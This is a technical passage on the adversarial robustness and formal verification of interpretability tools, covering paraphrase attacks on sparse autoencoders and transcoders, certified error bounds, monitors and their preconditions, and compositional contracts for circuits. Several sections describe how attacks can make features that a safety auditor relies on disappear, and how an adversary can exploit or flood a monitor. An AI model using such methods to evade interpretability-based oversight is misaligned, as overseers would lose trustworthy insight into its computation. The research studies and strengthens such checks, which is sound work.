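Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings in each, and altered the text before it at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym. A medium paraphrase replaces every content word before the chosen word. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the chosen word. They compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after an attack, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. For example, 14 shared features out of 20 give 14/26, or 0.54. The table shows the average over all layers of each model.

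| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
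| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The overlap drops in every row, but by very different amounts. In the main text, Ladner and Althoff give reductions of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones. These figures are only for the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the weakest of the nine replacement networks. GPT-2's transcoder, the least affected, still keeps about 14 of its 20 features on average after a major paraphrase.

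The attack also has more freedom than a person typing text. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations its paraphrases produce and took the smallest box containing them, with one range per coordinate. The attack then searched this box for the point with the least overlap. As with other regions built around text, most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence. In their opening example, four of the top eight features in Gemma 2 2B for a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment have biological labels. All four disappear at the point the attack found, but they do not report that any actual rewording achieves this.

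Attacks with real text also work on such features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added one token at a time, using gradients to choose it. A single token could leave only 20% to 30% of the original top features active. Even a synonym that another language model suggested, without trying to disrupt the features, removed about 30% of the top features.

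### A certificate for each layer

Overlap between features is a poor test of faithfulness by itself. An autoencoder that always showed the same 20 features would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also check whether the replacement network computes the same thing as the part it replaces. They call it *δ-equivalent* at a layer if, for every point h in the box,

- an autoencoder's reconstruction of h differs from h by at most δ in every coordinate, or
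- a transcoder's output on h differs from the MLP's by at most δ in every coordinate.

This is a worst-case contract. Its precondition is that the activations lie in the box, and its guarantee is that the imitation's error is at most δ. Nobody can compute the smallest valid δ exactly, but Ladner and Althoff bound it. The largest error an attack finds is a lower bound, and the smallest δ a verifier can prove is an upper bound. The verifier treats the difference between the two networks as a single network and computes a set containing all its possible outputs.

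For GPT-2's layer 1 autoencoder, the certified δ for a typical sentence was below 1, which is about as much as the attacks changed the residual stream itself. The certified errors grow in later layers, and a loose verifier cannot fully explain this, because the errors that the attacks find grow too. The gap between the limits depends on the size of the box, as the results for Llama's layer 1 autoencoder show.

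| Paraphrases | Largest error found by attack (median) | Certified δ (median) | Features the verifier could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

The last column counts how many of the 131,072 features might or might not be active somewhere in the box. The limits differ by a factor of four for minor paraphrases and a factor of ten for major ones. For major paraphrases, the verifier can rule out almost nothing about which features are active.

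### Retraining the replacement network

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 to make the certificate tighter. Their most successful method penalizes the size of the error set that the verifier computes, so the autoencoder learns to keep its errors small over the whole box and not just at the recorded points. This cut the certified δ by about 90% and shortened the explanation from an average of 74.4 active features on ordinary sentences to 13.9.

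The error was still large after the 90% cut. The median certified δ after retraining was about 50, while the median radius of the box was about 0.7. For a quarter of the test sentences, δ was above 870. The retraining also seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary activations. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes with a fixed radius of 0.1, the retrained autoencoder's median δ was 95, compared with 320 for the original. At a radius of 0.01, it was 30, compared with 11 for the original, so the original has the better certificate close to real activations.

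The verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the original 20 features. It computes the range of values that each feature can take in the box, and a feature passes if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. This test is strict because it lets all the rivals reach their highest values at once, so more features may in fact stay in the top 20. But a safety auditor who reads off 20 features could rely on only two or three of them at every point in the box.

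### Is the replacement network to blame?

If a paraphrase changes what the model computes, a faithful replacement network should show different features. GPT-2's computation may well be changing, since its next-token prediction flips on 21% of the minor paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff therefore attribute the low overlap after retraining to the model's fragility. But a flip can be trivial if two tokens were nearly tied, and the prediction stayed the same on the other 79% of paraphrases.

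Li and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, directly on the activations of three language models to detect a broad concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and usually no more than 2.3. The activations evidently still contained the concept even though the autoencoder's features had changed. But this result covers only broad concepts. The autoencoder reads the same activations as the probe, so the attacks must have changed something in them, and it could be a finer distinction that matters to the model.

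The certified δ does not have this problem, because it compares the model's own part with the imitation at the same activations, so the model's fragility cannot explain a large δ. However, the box around recorded activations weakens the guarantee. It may leave out a paraphrase that nobody recorded, and the certificate then does not cover that paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff would have preferred to start from every combination of synonyms and calculate which activations these can produce at each layer, but verifiers cannot yet do this for a whole model. Each certificate also covers only one layer, and whether such guarantees can be combined is a separate question.

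### Circuit size after adversarial training

Another way to resist an adversary is to train the model on attacks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests whether this also makes circuits smaller, which would make them easier to check. Starting from GPT-2 small, Elimadi trained one copy on a billion tokens of web text in the usual way. Six other copies saw the same text in the same order, but part of their training loss came from versions in which an attack had shifted the vectors that encode the words. The most robust copy's loss rose by 0.36 under attack, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy. Both still got over 99% of IOI prompts right.

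Elimadi then ranked the network's 32,491 edges by estimated importance to IOI and measured the faithfulness of the top edges at a series of circuit sizes, using resample ablation with the two names swapped. The robust copy's circuit reached 95% faithfulness with 2,000 edges, while the ordinary copy's needed 16,000. The robust copy's advantage looks less clear-cut at lower thresholds. At 85% both circuits needed 1,000 edges, and at 70% the ordinary copy's needed 512 and the robust copy's 1,000.

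| Edges kept | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust copy | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Elimadi uses the first circuit size that reaches the threshold. The robust copy passes 95% at 2,000 edges but falls to 92% at 4,000. If we require a circuit to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust copy needs 8,000 edges and the ordinary copy 16,000, a factor of two instead of eight. The ordinary copy's curve is also almost flat between 2,000 and 8,000 edges, so an error of one point could change the size at which it reaches 90% by a factor of two or four. The scores come from 200 prompts, a sample size at which Rai and colleagues found a typical noise margin of 5.6 points on other tasks and models.

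The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. All six adversarially trained copies reached 95% with 2,000 edges, and in a second pair trained on different web text, the adversarially trained model needed 2,000 edges and the ordinary one 8,000. But every comparison uses the same prompts, and Elimadi did not repeat the ordinary training to see how much its circuit size varies. Adversarial training also reduced the margin by which the model preferred valid years on the greater-than task, from 0.67 to 0.44.

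All the prompts were ordinary, so the study does not show whether the smaller circuits agree with their network under attack. A circuit could be vulnerable even if its network resists attacks, because the ablated edges may be what makes the network resistant.

### Narrowing the precondition

When a contract fails on an input, its writer can narrow the precondition to exclude that input. If the IOI circuit fails on kisses and necklaces, for example, the contract can exclude romantic objects. Engineers often do this, and a contract with a narrow precondition can still be useful. But an adversary can choose inputs that violate the precondition, so the contract protects a system only if someone can state the precondition exactly and check that an input meets it before relying on the guarantee.

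A precondition that lists what is allowed works better than one that excludes known failures. A precondition that bans only kisses and necklaces still admits a sentence with an untested ninth object, so the adversary can continue the search there. With a list of what is allowed, a short program can check whether a sentence fits one of the fifteen templates and uses only listed names, places and objects, and every other sentence falls outside the contract. However, the contract then covers hardly any of the sentences people write.

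*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes running a monitor beside a neural network to warn about risky inputs. A monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless, so the paper pairs the confidence in the monitor's verdicts with the probability that a future input gets a confident verdict. For a circuit, that probability would be the share of real prompts that meet the precondition. An adversary can also exploit a strict monitor by flooding it with inputs it must reject.

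Kalai and Kanade show that, in theory, a learner can decline to answer some inputs without adding much loss. In their model, an adversary replaces some of the test inputs with anything it likes, and their algorithm decides which inputs to abstain on. Its loss is at most the penalty for abstaining on the replaced inputs plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. That term is proportional to the complexity of the family of functions being learned, though, so for a family as rich as modern neural networks the bound is probably vacuous at realistic sample sizes.

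A precondition is easier to state at an interface where the values are few and have a clear meaning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the network as a black box whose estimates feed into a conventional control system. An algorithm takes a model of that system and a safety property, and removes every sequence of estimates that could lead to an error. The result is the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the whole system safe. A monitor can then check the network's estimates against this assumption while the system runs. Because the assumption is the weakest possible, the monitor raises no unnecessary alarms about the system as modelled.

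Inside a transformer, the box around recorded activations is also a precondition that a program can check. The program runs the model once up to the relevant layer and, for GPT-2, compares 768 numbers with their ranges. It is unclear whether enough new sentences would pass, since each box is built from one sentence and its paraphrases.

Conditions such as "this is an ordinary sentence about a gift" have no exact statement, and the natural substitute is a trained classifier. The adversary can then attack the classifier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this problem is hardly easier than the original one. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every input within distance r of a normal example, and accepts and correctly classifies the example itself. We can turn it into a classifier that needs no option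 to reject and withstands changes of up to r/2:

1. If the detector accepts the altered input, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within r/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the normal example lies within r/2. Whatever it finds lies within r of the normal example, so the answer is right. The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem is a good way to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The theorem concerns classifiers and small changes to an input, so it applies to circuits only by analogy. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt a precondition that relies on a learned detector nobody has seriously attacked.

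One precondition that always works is that the circuit and the network agree on this input. With mean ablation, anyone who has both can check this with one extra run. This precondition makes the contract a tautology, but the check is still useful to a company that relies on the circuit to explain individual answers, because it exposes any disagreement, including one an adversary has arranged. The check doesn't predict agreement on future inputs, and it compares only outputs. Wu and colleagues stress that a circuit can match the network at a single input while computing a vastly different function, so agreement on one prompt doesn't show that the circuit's explanation of the answer is right.

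### Evidence that would settle the point

An experiment could measure how well a sampled contract protects against an adversary. For example, the probabilistic contract for the greater-than circuit allows a divergence above 0.46 on at most 0.2% of pairs, so random search should need at least 500 tries on average to find a pair above that bound. Attackers with the weights could search by any method, as long as they submitted real text that met the precondition, and the researchers would count their tries. If guided attacks on many circuits took about as many tries as random search, a low failure rate would be a fair guide to security. If they took five, as in the driving simulation, sampling would protect only against accidental failures.

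The researchers should score d(x) rather than a ratio, because ratios produce outliers on single prompts. They should also record whether the network changed its own answer on each input where the attack succeeds, to distinguish a fragile model from an unfaithful circuit. Running the same attack on Elimadi's ordinary and robust copies, with circuits that are equally faithful on ordinary prompts, would show whether adversarial training makes the circuit's failures harder to find or only makes the circuit smaller.

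Unsuccessful attacks would not prove that no failing input exists, as the hash example shows. To prove that, a verifier would have to start from the words themselves, propagate every allowed substitution through the network, and certify an error bound close to the largest error that attacks can find. Until verifiers can do this for whole language models, the strongest guarantee against an adversary comes from fixing a finite list of allowed prompts and an ablation value, using a program to check whether a prompt is on the list, and running both the circuit and the network on every prompt in it.

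## Whether guarantees for the parts give one for the whole

Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, so a guarantee for the whole model will probably have to come from guarantees for its parts. GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Suppose a researcher has found a circuit inside every block, with the rest of the block ablated, and has evidence that each circuit agrees with its block. The kind of evidence determines what the researcher can conclude about the twelve circuits run in sequence.

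### Averages and failure rates

Mean scores for individual circuits don't limit the error of the circuits chained together. Suppose block 1 outputs 2 on every input, while its circuit outputs 12 on half of the inputs and −8 on the other half. The circuit's average is also 2, so its mean score is perfect. Block 2 is a single ReLU, and its circuit is identical. The two blocks together always output 2, but the two circuits together output 12 half of the time and 0 the other half, an average of 6. Larger errors in block 1's circuit could raise that average without limit, and neither score would change as long as the errors still averaged to zero.

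Average absolute errors for the parts can bound the average error of the whole, but this also requires a worst-case guarantee. If block 1's circuit is off by 0.1 on average, and block 2's circuit never magnifies the difference between two inputs more than threefold, then the chain's average error is at most 0.3 plus block 2's own average error. The threefold limit must hold for every pair of inputs that can arise, so it is a worst-case contract.

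Probabilistic contracts combine through the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If each of the twelve circuits fails on at most 0.1% of prompts, at least one fails on at most 1.2%, however the failures are related. The bound grows with the number of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a failure rate of at most 0.1% for each gives a bound of 15.6%.

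The chances that the contracts are false also add up. If each of twelve contracts has 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all twelve are correct is only 40%. To get 95% for the whole set, the researcher can divide δ by twelve, which requires 1.8 times as many clean prompts for each contract.

The sum is valid only if the researcher tested each circuit on the inputs its block actually receives. Suppose block 1 always outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a researcher tests block 2's circuit on numbers spread evenly over that range. The circuit fails only above 0.999, so its failure rate is 0.1%. If block 1's actual outputs are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, the circuit fails on 10% of them. If block 1 always outputs 0.9995, the circuit fails every time. In all three cases, both contracts are true and block 1's output meets the condition in block 2's contract.

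A better test runs the whole network on prompts from the task distribution and gives each circuit the activations that reach its block. If success means matching the block's output exactly, the union bound then covers the whole chain. On a prompt where no circuit fails, circuit 1 reproduces block 1's output, so circuit 2 receives its usual input, and so on to the end. But if success only means staying within a tolerance, circuit 2 receives a slightly wrong, untested input, and the union bound no longer covers the chain.

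The union bound is also a poor substitute for testing the chain directly. If 3,000 random prompts pass through all twelve circuits in sequence without a failure, the bound on the whole chain's failure rate is 0.1%, instead of the 1.2% from adding up separate tests, and each circuit is tested on the inputs it receives in the chain. Adding up separate tests makes sense mainly when running the whole chain is impractical, or when some parts have better evidence than a test.

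### Contracts with random inputs

The same difficulty appears in the theory of probabilistic contracts, which predates the work on circuits. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) was motivated by manufacturers who buy parts from different suppliers and need to know how reliable the assembled product will be. Its probabilistic contracts add a list of random inputs and their probability distribution to an ordinary contract. A component satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β over the random inputs, it meets its guarantee whatever values the other inputs take.

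Two components with levels β₁ and β₂ have a combined level of β₁·β₂. For twelve components at 99.9% each, the product is 98.8%, practically the same as the union bound. The theorem requires that the two components have separate random inputs and that neither produces a random input of the other. Consecutive blocks of a network break the second condition, because block 2's input is block 1's output. The contract for block 2 would prescribe a distribution for an input that block 1 already determines.

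Delahaye and Caillaud work around this with a "wrapper" that passes on either the random value or the other component's output. Block 2's contract then assumes no distribution for the value it receives, so the circuit's guarantee must hold for every possible value. In the example above, block 2's circuit fails on anything above 0.999, so its level drops from 99.9% to zero. The contracts can be combined because the wrapper replaces the probabilistic claim about the interface with a worst-case one.

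In the stochastic contracts of Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, an assumption or a guarantee can be a statement about probability. Block 1 could guarantee that its output stays below 0.999 with at least 99% probability, and block 2 could assume the same. This passes on the information that the plain range leaves out, but someone has to know that 0.999 is the value that matters.

### A simulated car and a simulated drone

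*ScenicProver* avoids the mismatch by testing components inside the complete system. It draws whole simulated runs from a single distribution, and every contract's probability refers to those runs. Two contracts that hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂ combine, by the union bound, into one that holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The framework multiplies the confidences, which assumes that the evidence for the two contracts is independent. Adding the two chances of error needs no such assumption and gives almost the same confidence, about 99.8% either way for two contracts at 99.9%.

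One case study covers a car with automatic emergency braking. Its perception system has to estimate the distance to the car in front within a given error, its controller has to brake fully when that distance is too short, and full braking has to slow the car by a given amount. The team proved the contract for the controller's safety filter with the proof checker Lean. They assumed a 99% probability that braking works as specified, in place of a result from a separate test.

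The car's perception system outputs the median of readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar and the laser are assumed to have manufacturer's guarantees that hold only under certain conditions, such as clear air for the laser. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera reads. This covers 35% of the simulated scenes without any testing, so all the simulation time went to the other 65%. Eight hours of simulation gave a guarantee, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing all the conditions for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%.

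The other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumed guarantees covered 53% of the scenes, and eight hours of simulation gave an upper bound of 0.19% on the failure rate, compared with 0.39% for testing the system as a whole. This reduction is about what we would expect from the zero-failure bound, because the same number of simulations now accounts for roughly twice as many scenes.

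In both studies the improvement comes from the proofs, because testing can then focus on the cases that nobody can prove. An equivalent for a language model would be a proof that a circuit works on certain kinds of prompt, with random testing for the rest. The interfaces in these systems are also unusually convenient, because a distance in metres has the same meaning in the sensor and in the brakes.

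Another reason for working with parts, given in *ScenicProver*, is that after a change only the changed components need new evidence. This is true of a proof that doesn't mention the changed component. It is less safe for a test, because the other components were tested on values that the old component sent them. If a developer retrains the camera and keeps the old test results for the rest of the car, those results may no longer reflect the distribution of inputs that the other components receive.

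### Checking every step of an explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) applies contract-like conditions to the inside of a transformer. It treats an explanation of a network as a program with as many steps as the network has parts. The program works with symbols, such as a list of clauses, and the network works with activations, so an explanation must also include translations from activations to symbols and back. These translations form the kind of interface that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for, one that defines the meaning of everything that crosses it.

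The explanation must then meet four conditions, which the team calls axioms. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Given the symbols read from the network's own activations, step i of the program produces the symbols read from the network's next activations |
| Prefix equivalence | The program, run from the beginning, has the same symbols after step i as the network |
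| Component replaceability | Replacing only part i of the network with step i leaves the final answer unchanged |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing all parts up to i with the program leaves the final answer unchanged |

The two component axioms apply to one step at a time, while under the two prefix axioms, errors can accumulate across steps. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting mismatches on test inputs and reporting the upper limit of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

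They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause can be satisfied in two ways. According to their explanation, the network first reads the formula as a list of clauses. Then 34 neurons check whether various assignments of true and false to the variables satisfy every clause, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. In the version below, small decision trees describe which assignments activate each neuron.

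| Step | Component equivalence, ε | Prefix equivalence, ε | Prefix replaceability, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Check assignments | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Combine the results | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If each of the three steps matches the network on an input, so does the whole program. By the union bound, the program's error is therefore at most the sum of the first column, 18.6%. The measured limit for the whole program is 1.3%, about fourteen times lower. Most errors in the middle step are harmless because the answer depends only on whether at least one neuron is active, and a mistake about a single neuron rarely changes that. The summed bound includes these harmless errors, and it would exceed 100% for six steps as inaccurate as the middle one.

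An explanation can also give accurate final answers while describing the individual neurons poorly. The team tried a simpler explanation, in which each neuron responds to any of a fixed set of assignments. It misdescribed the neurons on up to 30.9% of inputs, but its final answer was wrong on at most 0.3%, a lower error rate than that of the decision trees. Choosing between the two by their outputs would therefore favor the one that describes the network's internal state less accurately.

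In the first row, the symbols for the clauses matched on all 80,000 test formulas, but replacing the network's activations with a standard version of those symbols changed up to 4.2% of the answers. The network's activations contain something that the list of clauses leaves out, and later parts of the network use it. A contract that covers only the clauses would therefore hold at this interface without determining what the next block does.

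Requiring exact equality between steps lets the chain work without a tolerance, but the result then depends on how "equal" is defined. The ε of 0.004% counts two clauses as equal if they contain the same two terms in either order. When the order counts, ε is 84.9%. Palumbo and colleagues also checked an existing explanation of a network that performs modular addition. When they rounded the program's intermediate values to one decimal place, the second step failed to match on essentially every input. When they treated two states as equal if everything downstream responded identically to both, they found no mismatches.

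Earlier explanations of small networks usually came with only evidence of the kind the component axioms require. The paper considers that insufficient, for the reason the sums above illustrate, and presents its own four axioms as necessary but perhaps not always sufficient.

### Tolerances that grow

Worst-case contracts don't depend on any distribution. If block 1's outputs always meet block 2's precondition, it doesn't matter how common each output is. But each circuit only has to match its block within a tolerance, and the next block can magnify the error it receives.

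Suppose every circuit adds an error of at most d and at most doubles any incoming error. The error is then at most d after one block, 2d + d = 3d after two, and 2 · 3d + d = 7d after three. After n blocks the bound is (2ⁿ − 1)d, which is 4,095d for twelve blocks. To guarantee a final error below 0.5, each circuit would have to match its block to within about 0.00012.

The total depends heavily on the growth factor. If the blocks pass errors on without magnifying them, the total is 12d. A factor of 1.1 gives about 21d, and a factor of one half keeps the total below 2d however many blocks there are. In a transformer, each block adds an update to the residual stream, so an incoming error passes through and may also disturb the update. A factor of two means the update can shift by as much as the input did.

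These are upper limits on the error, which may be much smaller in practice because errors often cancel or fade. The compact proofs had the same problem when multiplying four matrices gave a bound far larger than the real error. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors. The preconditions have to allow for it too, because the twelfth circuit must work on inputs up to 2,047d away from anything the original network would give it.

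### Splitting a network for the verifier

Combining proofs works better when the aim is to prove a property of one network instead of comparing two. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that cuts a network into consecutive pieces and gives each piece to an existing verifier. The main benefit is lower memory use, because a verifier needs more memory as the network gets deeper and stops when the graphics card is full.

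CoVeNN has to find a condition for each cut that is loose enough for the earlier piece to guarantee and tight enough for the later piece to use. Each condition is a box, meaning one range for each value that crosses the cut. Duong and colleagues illustrate the search with a small network split into two pieces, where the first passes two numbers to the second.

1. The verifier quickly computes a safe box for the output of the first piece. The two numbers lie between −5 and 5 and between −10 and 10. The box is correct but too large for the verifier to prove the property of the second piece.
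2. CoVeNN searches for the most extreme outputs it can actually produce and finds ranges of −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. This box is probably too small, since the search may have missed something.
3. It tries a box in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove that the outputs stay inside, but its attempt yields ranges that it can prove, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
4. With this new box as the precondition, the verifier proves the property of the second piece, and the two proofs together cover the whole network.

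If the last proof fails, CoVeNN repeats the process, up to four times in the experiments. The tests covered 140 properties of seven networks, four of them image classifiers and three of them variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it. A property holds if the output stays nearly the same, or the label exactly the same, when a particular input changes slightly. The table shows how many of the 20 properties per network each method proved with the verifier NeuralSAT.

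| Network | Layers | Pieces | Without splitting | Split, first boxes only | Split, with refined boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

In total, Duong and colleagues proved 14 properties without splitting, 45 with the first boxes and 95 with refined ones. This is the strongest evidence that guarantees for parts of a neural network can combine into a useful guarantee for the whole. The scale is still modest, since CoVeNN needed at most three pieces and the largest network has about 706,000 parameters, less than 1% of GPT-2 small's.

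Each cut also loses information, because a box records the range of each value but not how the values vary together. Suppose the first piece outputs the same number twice, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the second piece subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the box allows anything from −1 to 1. Duong and colleagues reduce this loss by preferring cuts where few values cross and by making the pieces as large as the verifier can handle.

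This loss would be especially serious for a circuit contract. If Hadad and colleagues' combined network were cut with one box for the circuit's activations and another for the full network's, the boxes wouldn't capture that both networks started from the same input, which is the reason to expect them to agree. The interface would need a third set of ranges, for the differences between the two networks' activations. CoVeNN's experiments involve only one network at a time, so they don't show how well this would work.

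### Fitting each block's outputs into the next box

Ladner and Althoff propose a similar chain for language models, so that their certificates would also cover unrecorded paraphrases. The first box would contain the word vectors of every allowed combination of synonyms. A verifier would compute every output that block 1 can produce from this box and check that they all fit inside block 2's box. If this check succeeds for every pair of neighbouring blocks, the activations for every allowed combination of synonyms stay inside the boxes at every layer, and all the certificates apply.

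The proposal is still a plan. At layer 6 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff estimate that the box is about five times too small. They suggest that the verifier could take longer to compute a tighter output set, the developer could retrain the preceding blocks to make them less sensitive, or the next box could be larger. Any improvement in an early block also makes the later ones easier to verify.

Simply enlarging the boxes looks unpromising, judging by their experiment with boxes of a fixed radius on the same layer. When the radius rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the median certified error of the retrained autoencoder rose from 95 to about 18,000. The error may grow less for boxes around real paraphrases, because they are wide in only some coordinates. But a larger box also produces a larger output set, which the next box must contain.

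Even a complete chain would leave one problem open, because each certificate compares a replacement network with the model one layer at a time, at the model's own activations. Researchers who trace a circuit through features in several layers use several replacement networks at once, and the later ones receive the errors of the earlier ones. The calculation with growing tolerances then applies. For the retrained autoencoder at layer 6, the median certified error was about seventy times the median radius of the box, so the certificate allows the autoencoder's output to be far outside any box of that size.

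### What a circuit assumes about the rest of the network

Consecutive blocks connect only through the residual stream, but the IOI circuit works alongside 118 other attention heads in the same blocks. A contract for the circuit therefore needs an assumption, A, that those heads guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider finding suitable assumptions the main difficulty of assume-guarantee reasoning.

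Suppose that on a certain kind of sentence the circuit always favours "Mary" over "John" by a logit difference of at least 2.0. If we ignore normalisation, the other heads' direct contributions to the output are added to this lead. The network is then certain to answer "Mary" if the other heads never reduce the lead by 2.0 or more. This condition is A, and it concerns the 118 heads outside the circuit, which the circuit was supposed to let us ignore.

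Ablation doesn't establish that A holds. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages might reduce the lead by 0.1, which shows that the circuit gives the right answer for one value allowed by A. This test doesn't measure the range of values the heads produce when they run normally, because it replaces their outputs. Comparing the circuit with the intact network does show that, on the prompts compared, A held or its violation did no harm. But on another prompt the heads might reduce the lead by 2.5, and the network would answer "John".

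The closest thing to a proof of A is Hadad and colleagues' patching robustness, which covers all the values that the other components can take over a small region around an image. Covering a larger region would also require proving guarantees for the rest of the network. Those guarantees would depend on the circuit's, because the other heads also read what the circuit writes. This isn't circular in a transformer, since information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A proof could go through the layers in order, using the guarantees for one layer as the precondition for the next, but the boxes would grow in the same way.

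Components outside the circuit can also hide errors in the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if the explanation misdescribes two parts that duplicate each other, replacing either one with its description does no visible harm, because the other still supplies the right value. The backup route in Somani's quote-closing network is similar. A full test, like Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, would have to cover every possible combination of parts. Palumbo and colleagues formulate such a condition but note that nobody can evaluate it efficiently.

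### A trial on the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit would be a good test of whether combined guarantees are worth the effort, because its explanation is already divided into stages with identifiable intermediate results, such as the position of the repeated name. A researcher could write these stages as a program, define how to read each intermediate result from the activations, and measure each stage's failure rate on the same fresh prompts. The sum of these rates would be the combined bound, and comparing it with the failure rate of the whole program on those prompts would show how loose the bound is.

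The more important step would be to switch to new sentence templates afterwards, retest only the stages whose inputs had changed, update the sum, and only then measure the true failure rate. Guarantees for parts are useful if they correctly limit failures on prompts that nobody has run through the whole program. If every new set of templates requires retesting every stage, testing the whole program takes less work and gives a tighter bound.

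For worst-case contracts, the quantity to measure is each block's growth factor, which a gradient-guided search could estimate by looking for the small changes to real activations that the block magnifies most. If the search regularly found factors of two or more in GPT-2 small, multiplying the blocks' limits together would give a useless bound, and a proof would need either retrained blocks or a way to show that the worst cases can't all happen on the same input. If the factors stayed close to one, a tolerance of about 12d would be feasible. The decisive result would be a proof for a trained transformer that, on a realistic set of sentences, every block's outputs stay inside the next block's box and the total error is smaller than the network's margin for its answer over the alternatives.
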